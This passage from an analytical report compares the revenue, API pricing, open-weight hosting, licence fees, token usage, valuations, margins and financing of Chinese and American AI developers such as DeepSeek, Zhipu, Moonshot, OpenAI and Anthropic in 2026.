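| Chinese developer, with outside hosts serving three quarters | 125 million | $0.20 | $0.3 billion |

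People use the two models equally in every row, but the American developer earns ten times as much as the Chinese one, or forty times as much when outside hosts handle most of the requests.

At $0.15 a task, the seven Chinese companies' $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue would pay for about 71 billion tasks a year. At $2 a task, the American companies' $105 billion would pay for about 53 billion. These are not estimates of actual use, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell subscriptions and cheaper models, and part of the Chinese total comes from video. But the price gap alone could keep Chinese revenue at 10% of American revenue even if customers on both sides bought about the same amount of work.

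Most Chinese laboratories and cloud companies have raised their prices since the start of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and in August DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging more at peak hours. Yet *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes API price cuts of up to 99% by Chinese laboratories in the six months to early November, while at least one laboratory was trying to charge as much as the American leaders. Both accounts can be true, since a company may discount one model while charging more for another.

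American companies also cut their prices. On 30 July OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% and the API price of another model, Terra, by 20%. A week later it made Luna the default in the free version of ChatGPT, with unlimited text chats. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, then its most capable model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the cheaper models to competition for cost-conscious customers who were switching to Chinese suppliers.

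After an 80% price cut, use has to grow fivefold to bring in the same revenue. Chinese models can reduce American AI companies' income without earning their own developers anything, if a customer threatens to switch, gets a lower price and stays with the American company.

### Outside hosts

The release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash shows how quickly other companies can take over serving an open model. Developers had already praised the model under an anonymous name, Ox Alpha, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August 2026, Zhipu published its weights and offered it at a promotional half price on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests among many models and providers.

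Rival hosts appeared within hours. According to Epoch AI's account of the case, which 张 summarises, there were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. In the table, 100 represents the model's total use on OpenRouter at the start.

| GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter | At release | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's share of tokens | 88% | 22% |
| All tokens | 100 | 117 |
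| Tokens Zhipu served | 88 | 26 |
| Tokens other hosts served | 12 | 91 |

Total use rose 17% while Zhipu's own traffic fell by about 70%. Even if Zhipu had ended the promotion by then and doubled its price, its OpenRouter revenue from the model would have dropped by about 41%.

Rhodium found that companies that host a model usually pay its developer no licence fee, according to 虎嗅网. A host can therefore charge little more than the cost of computing, while the developer also has to recover the cost of training. Epoch AI found that a developer's share of tokens shrinks considerably when it charges more than the cheapest host.

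Zhipu's loss elsewhere is probably smaller than its experience on OpenRouter suggests. Developers on OpenRouter reach all the hosts through one interface, so they can easily switch suppliers, whereas customers who have bought Zhipu's Coding Plan have a reason to stay. The company's ARR rose from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in the same weeks.

Traffic for other models is split similarly. In the 24 hours before 16 September, outside hosts served about 75% of the tokens for Zhipu's GLM-5 on OpenRouter and about 70% of those for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to EconoTimes. Revenue can be split even more unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

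If DeepSeek's 8% share applied to every sales channel, its ARR of $0.5 billion would imply total spending on its models of about $6.3 billion a year, with $5.8 billion going to other companies that host them. Adding all of that $5.8 billion to the Chinese side would raise the ratio from 10.2% to 15.7%. That ratio is too high, because some of the hosts are Chinese clouds, such as Alibaba's, whose sales are already in the comparison.

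Companies can also build products on open models or run them internally. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service. Neither example shows how much, if anything, the Chinese developers earned. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity, but its use doesn't count toward any AI company's ARR.

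Not all of this use represents lost sales. Moonshot stopped accepting new users around the release of Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). It could not have served everyone who now uses the model through another company. An August 2026 essay in Fortune attributes Chinese developers' preference for open weights partly to such capacity limits, since publishing the weights let them leave much of the serving, and its cost, to overseas clouds.

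Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that a company without enough hardware can still gain influence from wide adoption and keep selling its own API access and subscriptions after others start hosting the model. He also argues that if Moonshot had kept K3 closed, some of the model's users would have chosen a different one and never become Moonshot's customers.

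### Licence fees

Moonshot is nevertheless trying to collect money from hosts. It published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which normally allows free commercial use. The modified licence requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have annual revenue above $20 million. Internal use is exempt, so a bank can run K3 for its own staff without paying, but Amazon would have to negotiate an agreement before selling access to the model.

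Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in early talks with Moonshot in August, according to a Reuters report cited by 虎嗅网. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue the three companies earn from its K3 model. They all still had to settle how to divide the money, who could see the data and how to audit the token counts. Moonshot has some bargaining power because K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for most businesses to run themselves.

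张 gives several reasons the licence may be hard to enforce. American copyright law generally requires a human author, and an automated training process produces a model's weights, so it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in them. Moonshot would also have to find out which companies were selling access to K3 and how much revenue they had.

If customers spent $1 billion a year on K3 through the three clouds, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $300 million and raise its ARR by nearly a third. The effect on the national comparison would be small, because hosts outside the comparison would have to sell about $3.5 billion of Chinese models a year on the same terms to raise the ratio by one percentage point.

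Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock in October and agreed to share the revenue with Zhipu, which has similar agreements with several other Chinese and foreign clouds. Zhipu has not disclosed what percentage it receives.

### What token counts measure

*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter in July. They were still far ahead in the autumn.

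| OpenRouter, trillion tokens | 7–13 September | 5–11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 61.2 | 86.7 |
| American models | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| All tokens | 127 | 172 |

The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and the October figures come from Chu's (2026) *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. By these figures, Chinese models were used nearly three times as much as American ones in the September week and more than four times as much in the October week.

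The national totals probably include only the most popular models. More than a third of all tokens belong to neither country in the table, and the five leading models account for 94% of the Chinese total in October. Chu also reports that tokens rose 51% in a week for Chinese models and 17% for American ones, but only 3.6% overall. Those rates are hard to reconcile unless some models entered the counted group that week.

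The companies with the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter also only partly overlap with those in Rhodium's revenue comparison. DeepSeek and Zhipu made the top two models in October, but the next three came from Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent, which are not in the comparison. Those three models handled a third of the counted Chinese tokens. ByteDance and Alibaba, which account for 60% of the Chinese ARR, had no model in the top five. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Its total traffic in that October week was less than ByteDance's Doubao models handled in one day in June.

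Spending on OpenRouter is divided very differently from tokens. If tokens from American models cost ten times as much as tokens from Chinese models, American models would have received 69% of the money spent on the two groups in October, with only 18% of the two groups' tokens. An expensive model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked eighth by tokens that week, could rank much higher by spending.

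A model can rank high in usage and still bring in little revenue. GLM-5.3-Flash came second in one week of October, with 12.2 trillion tokens. At Zhipu's announced price of $0.15 per million input tokens, those tokens would cost $1.8 million for the week, or about $95 million a year. If every token were billed at $0.50 per million, the higher of Zhipu's two announced rates, the yearly total would be about $320 million. If Zhipu still served 22% of the traffic, it would receive at most $70 million of that, about 4% of its September ARR.

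Ramp's data covers a broader group of buyers than OpenRouter's. According to Fortune, 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 paid a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. The share that bought Chinese models through these platforms must be lower, because the platforms also sell other developers' models. Nearly all firms on these platforms also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so only about 0.2% of AI-buying businesses seem to have used a platform without using either company.

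Ramp's measure would also miss a business that runs downloaded Chinese weights, buys access to Chinese models as part of a general cloud bill or subscribes to a product built on Kimi. The data is better evidence about which companies get paid than about which models American employees use.

### Income from abroad

Some Chinese developers earn much of their revenue from customers outside China. Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue from overseas users since late 2025, according to 虎嗅网. Overseas customers supplied 61% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 and 75% of Kling's ARR in March.

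Applying these shares to the three companies' figures in the comparison gives at least $1.3 billion of overseas ARR, about 12% of the Chinese total. The true share is higher if the other four companies have foreign customers. The 10% ratio therefore compares companies by where they are based, and the $10.7 billion does not measure the size of China's domestic market.

Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* cites an AI investor who thinks the spread of open models could shift future revenue away from closed American ones. But Rhodium warns that dependence on foreign customers brings geopolitical and compliance risks. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* reports that the United States added Zhipu to its "entity list" in 2025, which restricts its access to American technology, and that several state governments have banned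 DeepSeek from official networks.

These restrictions can reduce a developer's revenue more than they reduce use of its model. A business unwilling to send its data to a Chinese company may still use that company's open-weight model through an American host, which collects the payment.

### Weak demand or value passed on

A low revenue ratio could mean either that few people want Chinese AI or that many want it but users and hosts keep most of the benefit.

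Heavy use of Chinese models suggests that weak demand is not the reason for their low revenue. China's daily token use rose from 100 billion to more than 140 trillion in two years, according to Caixin Global (2026). That growth overstates the increase in value, because much of the use is free or nearly free and agents can use many tokens without doing much useful work. Zhipu is better evidence of demand, because its token use kept growing as its prices rose. Zhipu and Moonshot also had to turn buyers away, which suggests that demand was strong.

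Chinese customers are much less willing to pay for AI than US customers. Few Chinese consumers pay for chatbots, and businesses expect low prices. ByteDance's models handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June. At that rate, its $4 billion of ARR comes to about $0.06 per million tokens, and the average would be lower without income from video.

A Morgan Stanley forecast reported by iFeng suggests this may not change soon. The bank expects China's consumer AI business to be worth perhaps 294 billion yuan ($44 billion) a year in 2030, only slightly more than OpenAI's ARR in 2026.

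Many American businesses still pay several times as much for Claude or GPT, even though cheaper models are easily available. Some must think the results are worth the extra cost. Others may be avoiding legal risk or the work of changing suppliers, so they may not be choosing on quality alone.

Payments to outside hosts can explain only part of the gap. For the ratio to reach 50%, hosts outside the comparison would have to earn about $42 billion a year from Chinese models. That is about a quarter of Exponential View's estimate of worldwide generative AI revenue, and Ramp's data shows no sign of spending on that scale. The estimate for DeepSeek suggests that these hosts earn a few billion dollars a year, which would put the ratio in the low or mid teens.

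Lower prices probably pass on far more value than hosting does, but that value can't simply be added to the Chinese total, because some of the use would not happen at American prices. A customer who pays $0.15 to have a model check a document might not do so at $2.

How API customers respond to DeepSeek's August price increase can separate the two explanations. If they stay, they valued the model at more than they had been paying. If they move to a cheaper host of the same model, demand for the model is strong, but DeepSeek can't charge for it. Customers would show that demand depended on the old price only if they stopped using the model altogether.

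## Valuations, margins and financing judged against ARR

Chinese AI developers earn little from the use of their models, yet investors pay more for each dollar of their revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The usual measure of this price is the ARR multiple, a company's valuation divided by its ARR. A company worth $10 billion with an ARR of $500 million has a multiple of 20. A listed company's valuation is the market price of all its shares, while a private company's comes from its latest funding round. If investors in that round pay $1 billion for a tenth of the shares, they value the whole company at $10 billion.

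### Rhodium's multiples

iFeng gives the multiples that Rhodium Group calculated for five companies. Multiplying each one by the ARR in the comparison shows what the company would have to be worth.

| Company | ARR multiple | ARR, US$ billion | Implied valuation, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 163 | 0.5 | 82 |
| Moonshot AI | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Zhipu AI | 46 | 1.6 | 74 |
| OpenAI | 34 | 40 | 1,360 |
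| Anthropic | 21 | 65 | 1,365 |

Rhodium considers the valuations of Moonshot and DeepSeek excessive relative to their revenue, according to Finance.ua. Moonshot declined to comment on what it called market rumours and speculation, and DeepSeek did not respond. Rhodium applies this judgement to Moonshot at 50 but not to Zhipu at 46, a very small difference for calling only one price excessive. However, Zhipu's price is set by public trading, and buyers can read its accounts.

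The implied American valuations look too high. OpenAI's would be $1.36 trillion, but the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Caixin. A June comparison by China AI Map compares that $852 billion with ARR of about $25 billion, and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation with ARR of about $47 billion. This gives multiples of 34 and 20.5, almost exactly the same as Rhodium's. With the figures in Rhodium's revenue comparison, $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, the same valuations would give multiples of only 21 and 15.

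Rhodium therefore seems to have combined the American companies' spring multiples with their summer revenue. Press accounts of the study don't give the valuations behind the multiples, so this is an inference, but two matches this close are unlikely to be chance.

The older pairs are sound in themselves, since a valuation and an ARR should date from about the same time. By August, OpenAI's ARR was 60% higher than in the March pair, and investors would probably have paid more than $852 billion for the company. If its valuation rose no faster than its ARR, its August multiple was between 21 and 34. Moonshot's multiple is about one and a half times the top of that range and more than twice the bottom, so correcting the dates would strengthen Rhodium's point.

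DeepSeek's multiple is harder to reproduce. The company raised $7.4 billion in June, its first outside funding, at a valuation of just over $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That valuation is about 100 times its ARR, compared with Rhodium's multiple of 163. DeepSeek was already seeking more money in July, so Rhodium may have used the valuation under discussion. DeepSeek's ARR is also uncertain. If it was $1 billion, as reported in late September, even an $82 billion valuation would be only 82 times ARR.

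### How much growth a multiple assumes

A high multiple can be reasonable if ARR will soon be much larger. Suppose investors expect each company to be worth 10 times its ARR in three years, and want a return of 20% a year until then. Their money has to grow 1.73-fold over the three years, so:

Required growth in ARR = today's multiple × 1.73 ÷ 10

| Company | ARR multiple | ARR in three years compared with today | Yearly growth |
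|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 | 3.6 times | 54% |
| OpenAI | 34 | 5.9 times | 80% |
| Zhipu AI | 46 | 7.9 times | 100% |
| Moonshot AI | 50 | 8.6 times | 105% |
| DeepSeek | 163 | 28 times | 204% |

Moonshot would have to roughly double its ARR every year, which is slower than its recent growth. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* puts its annualised revenue at $200 million in April 2026, $300 million in June and $1 billion in August, after the release of Kimi K3. Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. At that level, a $50 billion valuation would be 25 times ARR. The multiple has already fallen from 67 in June, when China AI Map valued the company at about $20 billion.

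Anthropic's multiple also fell as the company grew. Early in 2026, PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) put Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at 27.1 times its ARR of $14 billion. By June the valuation was two and a half times as high, but ARR had more than tripled. The multiple a company deserves depends on more than its growth rate. PitchBook estimated that a dollar of Anthropic's revenue was worth about $2.20 of OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's existing customers were increasing their spending faster.

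DeepSeek would need to triple its ARR every year, from $0.5 billion to about $14 billion, which is a third more than all seven Chinese companies combined earn now. Such growth is possible, since Anthropic went from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, according to You and Bye. But Anthropic keeps its models closed and collects most of what customers pay for them, while DeepSeek receives an estimated 8% of what customers pay for its models.

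A commentary in 虎嗅网 argues that investors in Chinese developers are paying in advance for use that doesn't yet earn the developers revenue. For example, a business that runs Kimi through Amazon's cloud might later sign a contract with Moonshot. DeepSeek's $82 billion valuation looks much more ordinary on this view. If customers spend about $6.3 billion a year on its models across all hosts, as the 8% estimate implies, the valuation is only 13 times that spending. But DeepSeek has no claim on the other hosts' income and would need licence fees or new products to obtain any of it.

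Growth is also worth less to existing shareholders if the company funds it by issuing shares. An investor who owns 1% of a company worth $50 billion has a stake of $500 million. If the company's value doubles to $100 billion, but new shares by then make up a quarter of the total, the investor owns 0.75%, worth $750 million, a gain of 50% instead of 100%.

Some multiples are high without unusual growth. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*, Benjamin Zhou of the investment firm Jinqiu Capital says that some companies in its portfolio are pursuing two or three funding rounds at once, although their fundamentals have changed little. He thinks this could still be a healthy bubble because the money drives the industry's development. Even if the money helps the industry, it doesn't make a particular company worth its price. High American valuations are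 easier to justify in at least one respect. In *How does the market value an AI harness?*, the investor Tunguz finds that multiples of 100 times ARR, seen in 2021, have returned for American start-ups, but that growth is now about three times as fast.

### Gross margin and gross profit

An ARR multiple also doesn't account for gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Multiplying ARR by gross margin gives a rough yearly gross profit, which is the money available for research, staff and marketing. The table uses the margins published in iFeng and 虎嗅网.

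| Company | ARR, US$ billion | Gross margin | Date of margin (2026) | Yearly gross profit, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40 | 39% | First quarter | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | 65 | about 65% | Not specified | 42.3 |
| **Two US companies** | **105** | **55%** | | **57.9** |
| Zhipu AI | 1.6 | 26% | First half | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | about 45% | July | 0.23 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 18% | First half | 0.14 |
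| **Three Chinese companies** | **2.9** | **27%** | | **0.79** |

The combined ARR of Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax is 2.8% of the American pair's, but their combined gross profit is only 1.4%. If all seven Chinese companies had the same 27% margin, their gross profit would be 5% of the American total, about half the 10.2% ratio for revenue.

These figures are rough because several of the margins are older than the ARR. If OpenAI's margin has since risen to 50%, the three Chinese companies' share falls to 1.3%. If Zhipu and MiniMax matched DeepSeek's 45%, the share would be 2.3%. Anthropic also counts revenue gross and books its cloud partners' cut as a marketing cost, which isn't deducted from gross profit. Deducting the $6.5 billion assumed earlier for that cut would raise the Chinese share to 1.5%.

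Valuations differ more between companies as multiples of gross profit than as multiples of ARR. Anthropic is valued at 21 times ARR and about 32 times gross profit, OpenAI at 34 and 87 times, Zhipu at 46 and 177 times, and DeepSeek at 163 and 362 times.

Low prices alone do not explain the weak Chinese margins. DeepSeek's API reportedly had a gross margin of about 83% in July, close to the 80% or more that Anthropic earns on its API, even though DeepSeek charges far less. 虎嗅网 attributes this to DeepSeek's efficient models and infrastructure. If the API brings in nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue, the company-wide margin of 45% means that another 38 cents of each dollar of revenue pays for other services, probably mainly its free chatbot.

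Zhipu's overall margin fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the margin on its newer platform business was rising, so the overall decline makes that business look worse than it is.

A developer with a good gross margin may still be unable to pay for its next model. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development, largely because it trained more models. Its gross profit of $20.8 million covered 7% of that. At its August ARR and an 18% margin, MiniMax would earn about $72 million in gross profit in six months, about a quarter of its research and development spending in the first half.

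### Why the start-ups depend on the stock market

Rhodium bases its financing argument on losses of this size. Banks prefer to lend against assets they can sell, such as data centres. Chinese model developers have few of these, so they raise money mainly by selling shares.

Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan ($26.7 billion) from private investors, stock market listings and later sales of new shares. That is nearly seven times their combined ARR of $3.9 billion, and it excludes the $5 billion that Zhipu raised in September.

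When valuations fall, a company has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. Moonshot reportedly plans to raise about $3 billion through a listing in Hong Kong. If investors value the existing company at $50 billion, the new shares would make up 5.7% of the total. At Moonshot's June valuation of $20 billion, they would make up 13%.

The stock market also affects unlisted companies, because private investors base their offers partly on the price they expect when the company lists. Wang writes in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese commentators compare such speculative chains to a children's game in which players pass a flower around while a drum beats, and whoever is holding it when the drum stops loses.

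DeepSeek depends on the market in another way, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, makes its money by trading Chinese shares. Fortune thought in July that High-Flyer could pay for years of research, but *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder has since said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

### Parent companies, cheap loans and state funds

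ByteDance and Alibaba are less exposed to share prices because they can support their AI businesses with other income. The credit rating agency Moody's found that internal cash flow and reserves covered much of the new spending by Chinese cloud companies, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms’ AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

Large Chinese groups can also borrow cheaply. The median interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, while the five large American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. On $10 billion of debt, that difference comes to about $160 million a year in interest. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September 2026, more than the four start-ups had raised from shareholders in eight months.

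WireScreen (2026) found that Tencent had invested in all five of China's leading AI start-ups and Alibaba in three of them. Alibaba is also MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. Tencent and Alibaba have reasons an ordinary fund doesn't to keep a developer in business, such as selling it computing power.

Rhodium Group accepts that the large cloud groups' other businesses can cover part of the gap. But domestic consumption accounted for 57% of the groups' revenue in 2025, so weak household spending limits how much those businesses can contribute. Capital spending alone understates the pressure on the groups' cash. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent spent 59 billion yuan on investment and made another 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which reduced its operating cash flow.

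Cheap loans do little for a start-up without collateral, and AI hardware isn't always good collateral because lenders can't easily predict what a processor will be worth in two or three years. 虎嗅网 describes a company in Sichuan that sold its processors to leasing firms and rented them back to raise cash for more. The company went bankrupt, and 15 leasing firms took losses in the second quarter.

State funding is substantial, but most of it goes to areas other than models and applications. State funds and related bodies supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to iFeng. Their share in chips and servers was 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, added 14%. Private investors supply most of the money for models and applications. Rhodium Group expects even a more aggressive state programme to concentrate on chips. More domestic chips could lower the start-ups'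 computing costs, but the start-ups would still need money to pay for computing.

Chinese state money has not attracted private investment on the American scale. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* attributes this to expected returns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell a new data centre's capacity to customers worldwide, while Chinese cloud companies sell mostly at home, where price competition is intense.

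American companies have also become more dependent on investors' willingness to fund them. Buyers placed orders for almost $5 of bonds for every dollar the large technology groups offered in February 2026, but less than $2 in July. A company has to repay bonds with interest but owes its shareholders no fixed payments, so a weak stock market is more likely to slow a Chinese start-up's expansion than to make it default.

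Logan Wright expects financing constraints to be "probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run. Zhipu's experience in September partly supports him, since new money eased its computing shortage and let it raise its revenue target. But in November Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia hardware in overseas data centres. If they can't access chips, additional funding will buy less computing.

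A fall in Chinese technology shares has already tested Rhodium's argument. The STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 43% between late July and 20 November, according to Stan. The best-known start-ups still raised money. Zhipu raised its $5 billion in September, and Moonshot reportedly closed a round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion, although its valuation had stopped rising. DeepSeek is more exposed because it plans to list on that board in 2027. A 43% fall would cut its implied valuation from $82 billion to about $46 billion, below the valuation investors paid in June.
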